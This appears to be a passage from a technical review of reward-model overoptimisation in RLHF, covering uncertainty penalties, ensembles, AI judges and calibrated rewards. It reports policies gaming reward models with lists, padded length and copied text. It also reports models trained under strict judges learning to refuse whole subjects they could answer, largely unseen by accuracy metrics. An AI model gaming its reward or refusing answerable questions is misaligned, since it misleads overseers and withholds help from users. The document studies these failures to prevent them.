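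Two formulas fitted the gain in true quality. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

In best-of-$n$, the policy writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. The constant $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how strongly exploitation reduces the gain. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, quality peaks at a quarter of the divergence that erases the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then held for $n$ up to 60,000.

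True quality peaked higher with larger reward models and more comparisons, and a larger policy did not overoptimise more. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier, because true quality at a given divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

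Random error alone cannot explain the fall. If each score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of constant size, a higher score would still mean higher quality on average. Only a fraction of each gain in score would be real, equal to the variance of true quality divided by the total variance, but that fraction is never negative. So the reward model must make larger errors on some answers than on others, or make systematic mistakes such as overrating length. Lowering uncertain rewards can help when errors are larger on some answers. It can help with systematic mistakes only if the overseer is unsure about the answers it overrates.

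How far a policy can safely move also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the best achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. In this model, $K$ should therefore grow in step with $\log M$, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising $K$ by only about 0.7. In experiments with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, peak quality closely followed the predicted curve. The experiments tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

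### The same doubt can raise a reward or lower it

Suppose a reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards $p(r)$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, but RLHF needs a single number. A developer who only wants to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty should use $\mu$ and ignore the variance, because the objective depends on the reward only through its mean. Hahami and colleagues derive two other formulas, whose variance terms have opposite signs.

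One comes from averaging over the uncertainty in a different place. The optimal policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $r$ is uncertain, a developer can average this multiplier over the possible rewards and then ask which fixed reward would have produced the same result:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

The exponential function curves upwards, so a chance of a very high reward raises the average of $e^{tr}$ more than an equal chance of a very low reward reduces it. For a normal distribution, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tr}]=\mu t+\sigma^2t^2/2$. Setting $t=1/\beta$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty raises the reward. Hahami and colleagues derive this rule from Bayesian inference by treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal.

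The other answer comes from imagining an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaling, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting this $Q$ gives the expression on the right, which equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal distribution.

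The earlier answers A and B both had an estimated reward of 2.0, with uncertainties of 0.2 and 1.5. At $\beta=1$, the first rule raises A's reward to 2.02 and B's to 3.13, which triples the odds of B over A. The second lowers them to 1.98 and 0.88, which triples the odds of A over B. The choice between the rules can't be made on mathematical grounds alone. Favouring B makes sense if the reward model is as likely to underrate an uncertain answer as to overrate it, and the developer will soon check what the policy tries. Favouring A makes sense if training pushes the policy to find mistakes in a fixed reward model.

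The developer also chooses the size of the deduction. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the KL penalty for simplicity, and note that a developer can set them separately. When they are the same, the deduction is proportional to $1/\beta$, and the policy then divides every reward by $\beta$ again. Loosening the KL penalty tenfold therefore makes uncertainty lower an answer's log-odds by a hundred times as much. B's extra uncertainty lowers its log-odds against A by 1.1 at $\beta=1$ and by 110 at $\beta=0.1$.

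### Eight high scores and two low ones

In practice, the distribution usually comes from an ensemble. If eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and the other two score it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the sample variance is 0.71. The table shows the reward under each rule.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the multiplier, exact | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
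| Guarding against an adversary, exact | 0.18 | −0.23 | −0.84 |
| Normal approximation, $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ | 0.24 | −0.11 | −2.96 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At $\beta=0.5$ the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%. As $\beta$ grows, the exact pessimistic value approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the minimum. So two common rules for ensembles, taking the mean and taking the lowest score, are the extremes of one formula. A third common rule, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, matches the formula when the scores are normally distributed.

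These scores are not normally distributed, and at $\beta=0.1$ the normal approximation gives −2.96, although no member scored the answer below −1. The exact value can never fall below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because one stray low score can dominate the exact formula. But a small ensemble estimates the variance badly, with a typical error of 71% for five members. A developer who uses the approximation could limit the deduction so that the result never falls below the lowest member's score. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so the case for any of these rules depends on other work.

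### Where ensembles help

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model defined true quality. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data from different random starts.

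In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using the minimum or the variance penalty produced no overoptimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that quality fell considerably.

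They also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when training penalised the variance. This is the most direct evidence that pessimism works as intended, because the penalty largely kept the policy from drifting towards answers on which the reward models disagreed.

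### Where every member is wrong

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, partly because they used preferences from people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

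Reward models can agree on how much better one response is than another but still give the two responses different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. This removes most of the false disagreement before the scores are combined.

Ensembles of five reward models helped, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-$n$ answers chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining runs beat the starting model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference. Taking the mean usually worked best or nearly best, and taking the minimum did worse overall.

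The policies still exploited the ensembles. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers. The individual reward models all rewarded the same habits, so their scores differed too little for a penalty on disagreement to have much effect. Scores within an ensemble tend to differ on close calls between familiar answers, but far from the training data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

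Disagreement among reward models can greatly understate their error. Suppose five reward models each have an error with variance 1, and the correlation between any two errors is 0.8. The variance among their scores is then about 0.2, and a penalty based on disagreement reflects only this variance. But the error of their mean score has a variance of 0.84. Adding more models can't lower that below 0.8, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

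*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but reward hacking persists if the members share errors. The paper also shows that the loss from a wrong reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. Overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds by 1.6 at $\beta=1$, but by 148 at $\beta=0.1$.

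Another approach is to remove common biases from the reward model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds rewards from a sparse set of non-negative factors to suppress accidental associations between reward and length or style. It reports less overoptimisation and better results on unfamiliar data.

### Making a doubtful score matter less

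*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its reward. An uncertain score moves the policy less, whether it is high or low, so the method is closer to learning less from uncertain scores than to pessimism.

For each combination of policy and reward source, they trained 80 policies with ordinary reinforcement learning and 80 with the variance-aware version. Average reward did not differ significantly in any of the seven combinations. The variance between training runs fell by a factor of between 2.5 and 9, and fewer runs ended below the starting model:

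| Policy | Source of the reward | Ordinary training | Variance-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |

Ordinary training seems to have achieved very little in the last row, since almost half of the runs ended no better than they began. In the three Mistral rows, the researchers asked a language model for a range of scores, drew the training reward at random from that range and treated its midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore random and centred on the truth, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit. The GPT-2 test is more realistic, because a separate, larger reward model measured the results. Banerjee and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their method makes training more predictable,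 but much weaker evidence that it prevents reward hacking.

Pan and colleagues also reduce the effect of a doubtful score, but they shrink the answer's advantage in GRPO instead of deducting from its score. In their example, the overrated wordy answer's score of 20 brings the group's mean to 9, so the good answer, which scores 8, has a negative advantage. If the wordy answer's weight falls to zero, the policy learns nothing from it, but the mean stays at 9. Deducting 15 from the wordy answer's score would lower the mean to 5.25 and make the good answer's advantage positive.

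Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each reward, and they adjust the ranges until 90% of held-out rewards fall inside them. They tested the model on the half of each test set with the narrowest ranges. On UltraFeedback, its mean squared error was 0.383, compared with 0.473 for an ensemble tested on its own most confident half and 1.481 for a reward model tested on a random half. Their abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, but they trained no policies, so these experiments could not show that. The 90% guarantee also assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift during training could make the ranges unreliable, and optimizing a policy for high scores produces such a shift.

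*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes down-weighting rewards in proportion to uncertainty. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 lowers positive rewards but raises negative ones. A factor of 0.2 changes a reward of 2 to 0.4 and a reward of −2 to −0.4, so an uncertain bad answer would score higher than an equally bad certain one. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so whether multiplying raises or lowers an answer's reward could depend on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

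### Which uncertainty estimate to trust

All these methods depend on a good estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to get one. The first uses an ensemble of small output networks on top of a single frozen language model. The second uses an ensemble of lightweight adapters that modify the whole model. The third randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained model and measures how much its implicit rewards vary. The fourth puts a Bayesian output layer on a frozen model. Each method gives every answer a range of plausible rewards, and a verdict on which of two answers is better counts as confident if their ranges do not overlap. The main score favours confident verdicts that are right and penalises confident verdicts that are wrong.

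The comparison covered models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training datasets, and no method was best in every case. The starting model mattered more than the method, and the two methods that use a frozen model did much better when that model was already tuned for scoring answers. Improvements flattened out as models grew, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models.

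*RewardUQ* compares uncertainty estimates without training policies, to separate their quality from everything else that affects reinforcement learning. The test used a fixed set of answers from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. This leaves out the hardest case, in which a policy under training produces answers chosen for their high scores, and the estimates could rank differently there. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with a common pretraining run overrate the same answers, and the same may be true of output networks on one frozen model, which share all of its features.

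### The price of caution

Lowering uncertain rewards can penalise good answers even when the uncertainty estimate is perfect, because unfamiliar answers are not always bad. Suppose a policy writes two proofs, a correct one that uses an unusual method and a familiar one with a gap. The reward model scores the first at 3.0 with an uncertainty of 2.0, and the second at 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. At $\beta=1$, pessimism deducts half the squared uncertainty, which reduces the scores to 1.0 and 1.46, so training favours the flawed proof. The high uncertainty was accurate, since the reward model could not reliably assess the unusual method, but the deduction treated it as evidence against the proof. Having a stronger judge check the proof would have helped more than lowering its reward.

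*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-$n$ sampling. It subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each response's reward, and the estimate should be high for responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. This guards against strange answers that exploit the reward model, but it also penalizes good answers that are original. A policy trained this way stays close to what its overseer can already judge. If declining to answer is the only response that avoids a large penalty on a difficult subject, the policy may learn to refuse the whole subject.

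The effect of lowering uncertain rewards also depends on the kind of uncertainty. If 55 of 100 readers want a short answer and 45 want a long one, their disagreement doesn't mean that either answer's reward is too high. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* counts uncertainty about preferences as well as uncertainty in the model. Lowering rewards when readers disagree would push the policy towards answers that nobody feels strongly about, even if most readers would prefer something else. Ensembles have an advantage here because their members can all predict the same split among readers.

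For mistakes that every reward model shares, developers need a source of correction other than the overseer's uncertainty. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model read the policy's answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. The bad habits spread to most answers and even into the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and gave better results. Penalties during training still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the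 habits they had found.

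## What happens when an AI judge's confidence sets the reward?

A language model that compares two answers produces a probability along with its choice, and developers have trained on that probability since the early days of AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used it to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. A language model instead applied a short list of principles written by people, called a constitution. The researchers still used human labels to train the assistant to be helpful.

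For each comparison, the judge received a conversation, two replies marked A and B, and a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply. The prompt stopped before the answer, so the judge's next token was its verdict. If the judge gave "(A)" a probability of 0.42 and "(B)" a probability of 0.28, dividing each by their sum would give 60% for A and 40% for B. Bai and colleagues used these percentages as soft labels to train a reward model. When they tested a judge with 52 billion parameters on comparisons with known answers, its percentages were reasonably well calibrated.

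Asking the judge to reason step by step made large judges more accurate but made their probabilities too extreme. The verdict token usually just repeated the reasoning's conclusion, with a probability close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, changing anything above 60% to 60% and anything below 40% to 40%.

### What clamping changes

A soft label pulls the reward model's margin towards a finite value, so clamping limits how far apart two scores should end up. The table shows what happens to a 99% verdict if the reward model learns the target margin exactly and the policy reaches the optimum.

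| Label used for a 99% verdict | Target margin | Odds multiplier at β = 1 | Odds multiplier at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (no clamping) | 4.60 | 99 | about 10²⁰ |
| 80% (clamped to 20–80%) | 1.39 | 4 | about 1 million |
| 60% (clamped to 40–60%) | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |

Clamping doesn't recover the doubt hidden by the judge's reasoning. Almost every verdict was near 0 or 1, so almost every pair got the same 60/40 label, whether the judge had found it easy or difficult. The reward model can recover some of the difference by training on many similar pairs. If the judge picks the politer reply in nine pairs out of ten, the clamped labels average 58% and the margin settles at 0.32, compared with 0.41 if the judge picks it every time. With hard labels of 0 or 1, the margin would settle at 2.20 in the first case and grow without limit in the second.

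Clamping therefore mostly weakens the reward's overall effect on training. Cutting the margin from 4.60 to 0.41 has about the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by 11. But clamping applies only to harmlessness. The same reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which the researchers did not clamp, so harmlessness also lost influence relative to helpfulness.

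Bai and colleagues compared the types of label by looking at the trained models' responses, and they report no scores. Without step-by-step reasoning, soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, which they attribute to the soft labels being well calibrated. With reasoning, clamping the judge's probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the models learned to give more extreme responses. Models trained for too long could also become harsh, or tell people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts. Weakening the training signal overall would reduce such excesses even if the judge's confidence carried no information, so only the comparison without reasoning supports using confidence itself.

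### From soft labels to direct rewards

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) kept the soft labels and corrected for the order of the answers. They had Google's PaLM 2 models compare each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the probabilities. The smallest judge chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs, and the largest on 18%. Suppose a judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes first. Each answer then gets 90% in one order and 10% in the other, for an average of 50%. Averaging removes the bias, but it also trains the reward model to treat the answers as equally good, even though the judge's probabilities contain no information about their quality.

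People preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time over those the model wrote before reinforcement learning, compared with 73% when the labels came from people. In conversations meant to provoke harmful replies, 88% of replies were harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. These results show that soft AI labels can work about as well as human ones. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels for the extra information they carry, but they didn't train a model on hard AI labels for comparison, so the results don't show how much the softness helped.

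Lee and colleagues also tried an alternative to clamping: sampling the judge's reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts. With 16 samples, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with larger drops when the sampling was more random. Four samples gave nearly the same results as 16, so the more likely cause is worse reasoning in each sample. But they checked only which answer received the higher probability, and they used only pairs on which human annotators had been very confident. Averaging might still give better probabilities on close calls, where soft labels matter most.

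Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model. During reinforcement learning, they asked the judge to rate each response from 1 to 10, read the probability of each rating, and used the average

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A judge split evenly between 2 and 9 gives 5.5, the same as a judge split between 5 and 6. Doubt about the rating neither raises nor lowers the reward, so this is the rule of taking the mean. People preferred summaries trained this way to summaries trained through a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length, with judges of the same size. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons: the judge's opinion reaches the policy directly, and a reward model becomes outdated as the policy's writing changes.

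It isn't always clear what an AI judge's probability refers to. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that when a model applies a written principle, its verdict is evidence, drawn from its pretraining data, of how people use the words in that principle. That evidence may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both. A judge's 60% probability that response A is less harmful could therefore mean that A is probably less harmful, or that about 60% of people would say so. Coyne considers yes-or-no labels defensible for questions of fact and graded labels more appropriate for community standards, because the aim there is to estimate how opinion is split.

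### Constitutional training in 2026

Recent descriptions of constitutional training differ in how much the judge's confidence affects the model's training. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. A ranking records which response is better, but not how sure the judge was.

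*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training a model in three stages, first on synthetic documents about a constitution, then on answers that another model wrote with the constitution in view, and finally with 60 steps of GRPO. In the GRPO stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each answer against the constitution, and its verdict supplies the reward. Even if the verdicts were graded, standard GRPO would normalize away their scale. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead derives a rubric from the constitution and has language models score responses against it.

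*Self-CTRL* (2026) still uses soft scores to train a model to describe its own safety policy and behave consistently with that description. The main reward is the average score from eight AI jurors, read from their next-token probabilities. A separate judge, whose score is read the same way, penalises unwarranted refusals.

Averaging several judges can reveal doubt that one judge's probability does not show. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied constitutions that language models extract from preference data. Votes from different models agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes from the same model. Even with the principles held fixed, an AI judge and a majority vote gave the same verdict only 73% of the time. So when one judge is 95% sure how a principle applies, another judge reading the same words may not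 share that confidence.

### Training on a calibrated probability

Mathematics is a cleaner test because the developer can check the judge's confidence against known answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge's probability that a solution is correct as the reward. They work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, so they had a stake in the result, although the judge is publicly available.

The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and a specially trained output layer. It reads a problem and a solution and returns a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked the question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the average $p$ with a two-parameter formula:

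$$r=\sigma\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ were chosen to fit 1,024 labelled solutions by four other models and stayed fixed during training. The judge never saw the reference answers.

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. Only the reward changed between runs. One control used random rewards, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are meaningless. A second used the answer key. The third used a "softmax judge", the judge's underlying language model with its ordinary token probabilities in place of the special output layer. It used the same prompt and averaging over orders, but had its own fitted values of $a$ and $b$.

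The table gives accuracy on MATH500 (a set of 500 competition problems) and the two judges' errors on the solutions the policy wrote during training.

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

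Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so the judge's reward clearly caused the improvement. FuturixAI's judge also did as well as the answer key, with an uncertainty of about 1.7 points either way. Its calibration held up as the policy changed, with the average reward staying 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The policy therefore did not learn to write solutions that the judge overrated.

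### How much did calibration contribute?

Better calibration accounted for at most a small part of the gain. The softmax judge had almost twice the calibration error, but training with it still produced 3.35 of the 4.65 points. The remaining 1.3 points could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 and each reward had only one training run. Halfway through training, the model trained with the softmax judge was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better model.

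Even a reliable difference of 1.3 points would not have measured the value of calibration, because both judges were calibrated the same way. Calibration reduced a raw 99% to 92% for the softmax judge and to 98.5% for FuturixAI's. The judges also differed in how well they ranked solutions. When only one of eight solutions was right, FuturixAI's judge put it first 59% of the time and the softmax judge 52%. Because calibration changes a judge's probabilities but never their order, the researchers could have isolated its effect by training on the same judge's probabilities before and after calibration.

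Calibration may also matter less here than ranking. If a judge underrates all eight solutions to a problem by 0.1, the error disappears when Dr. GRPO subtracts their average reward. If it underrates only the correct ones, the training update shrinks but keeps its direction, and Adam can restore much of its size. In 57% of the groups, the eight solutions were all correct or all wrong, so better judgement could hardly help there.

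The judge was overconfident on the hardest problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on the 1,758 problems that the untrained model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave solutions to these problems an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The likely cause is that the calibration formula was fitted on solutions that were correct 36% of the time. That rate is higher than on the hard problems and lower than on the full training set, where the judge was slightly underconfident. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the formula on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems.

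In this run, correct solutions earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. This gap of 0.32 gave a weaker training signal than the answer key, where the gap is 1. The judge's overconfidence explains only part of the small gap, because the reward also gave wrong solutions credit for the steps before their first error. After 50 training steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the answer key, a difference that could again be due to chance.

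### Rejecting answers that the judge believes

Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy had to answer every problem, but a model that may decline can learn something quite different from the same judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right would therefore answer whenever that chance was above 50%.

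The study included 814 training runs with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO for 120 steps. Each run trained a model on 750 questions from one of three public datasets and tested it on about 750 others. The judges included five open models about the same size as the trained models, each of which gave a probability that an answer was correct.

Accepting every answer that a judge rated above 50% likely to be correct didn't work. One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of answers at that cut-off, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-off until each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. For three of the judges, this took a cut-off between 97% and 99.8%, so most of the answers they rejected were ones they had rated as probably correct. For example, Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 96% chance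 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its cut-off was 98%, so the answer earned no reward.

The judges' confidence was especially low for answers about states that no longer exist. The 750 training questions from one dataset included 17 about capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those correct answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before training, none of which had appeared in the training questions. It still answered 99% of questions about the capitals of 65 present-day countries.

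Llama could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the judge's low confidence either. In a separate test on general trivia, the same judge could itself answer 67% to 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer.

Part of the refusal came from strictness alone. Yue and Vance trained other models with an answer key that randomly rejected correct answers, often enough that these models declined as many questions overall as the judge-trained models did. Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 19%. With the four judges they studied most closely, Llama refused 89% to 98% and Qwen2.5-7B refused 53% to 82%.

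### Twelve verdicts decide a whole subject

To test whether the 12 verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in training with a fixed answer key. They copied the key from another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals refused by Llama | Known capitals refused by Qwen2.5-7B |
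|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs, which sometimes differed a lot. With no rejections, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other 54%. But every run with 12 rejections refused more than any run with none.

The effect was even clearer with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the real answer key. Changing the 12 verdicts from accepted to rejected raised Llama's refusal rate in one category of questions from 5% to 90%, averaged over three runs each. Its overall reward on new questions fell only from 74.1 to 71.4 out of 100, and it declined slightly fewer questions in total. A developer watching accuracy and the overall refusal rate would see little sign of the change.

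The trained models turned the judges' partial doubts into rules about which subjects to avoid. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with that judge refused 89% of the first group and 5% of the second. At the strict cut-off, Llama also refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, so in effect the judge's view of a particular answer hardly mattered.

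A vote among five judges did no better. Yue and Vance accepted an answer if at least three judges did, and set the cut-offs so that the panel accepted 35% of answers. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers, and after training, Llama refused 95% of the questions about capitals and Qwen2.5-7B refused 85%. Judges from different companies tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of these four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The panel did distinguish right from wrong answers better than its individual members, so with a looser cut-off it could have rejected as many wrong answers and only 2 to 4 of the 12 correct ones. Yue and Vance did not train with that looser cut-off.

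The judges' other mistakes spread much less to new questions. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that question. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. Knowledge also spread poorly. Graders that knew the right answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than a grader with no knowledge. A model can't apply a verdict on one fact to another, but it can recognise that a new question concerns a former state, and it can copy the form of an answer. Models trained by a grader that rewarded long answers gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

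The training harmed Llama's answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?" as well as those about former states. Llama refused 83% of the "In what country" questions it had reliably answered correctly before training, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training on the answer key.

### Letting the model grade itself

If a judge's knowledge barely carries over to new questions, the model might learn to abstain just as well without a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated the majority answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This method needs no judge because it measures confidence by how often the model's own answers agree.

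On new questions, models trained this way scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than models trained on the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). Llama refused to name 11% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 9%. The method has no separate judge whose doubts the model could pick up, but it can still discourage the model from answering on subjects it is unsure about.

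The method failed in one of six combinations of model and dataset. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time, so training rewarded many wrong answers and the model fell 3.4 points behind. Requiring 27 agreeing samples instead of 20 fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to discover that the model is overconfident. Using a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its ordinary cut-off gave scores 2.0 points higher on average than using the model's own vote, and neither model lost any former-state capitals.

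### Ignoring a doubtful answer or rejecting it

The cut-off caused the damage because a rejected answer earned less than "I don't know". Suppose a model answers "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once, and the judge gives "Rome" a 96% chance of being right. The table shows the advantages GRPO would compute under four ways of handling the judge's remaining 4% doubt.

| Treatment of "Rome" | Advantage of each "Rome" | Advantage of "I don't know" |
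|---|---|---|
| Reject it, with a reward of 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Use the probability, 0.96, as the reward | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Remove it before computing the group's mean | none | 0 |
| Compute the mean with a reward of 0, then ignore it | none | +2.65 |

Rejecting "Rome" teaches the model to avoid the question, while rewarding it with 0.96 teaches the model to answer. Removing it before computing the mean reward teaches the model nothing. If the developer removes it afterward, the zero rewards still make "I don't know" look like the better response.

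Ignoring doubtful answers leaves the model untrained on a subject, which is safer than teaching it to avoid the subject, but the model can still become cautious about it. Llama refused 31% of the questions about capitals even when none of the 12 answers was rejected, because it had learned caution from rejections elsewhere. Some doubtful answers are also wrong, and the model will go on giving them if they are ignored. Yue and Vance tested neither this approach nor using the judge's raw probability as a reward. That probability might have preserved the answer "Rome", but the judges also gave high probabilities to many wrong answers.

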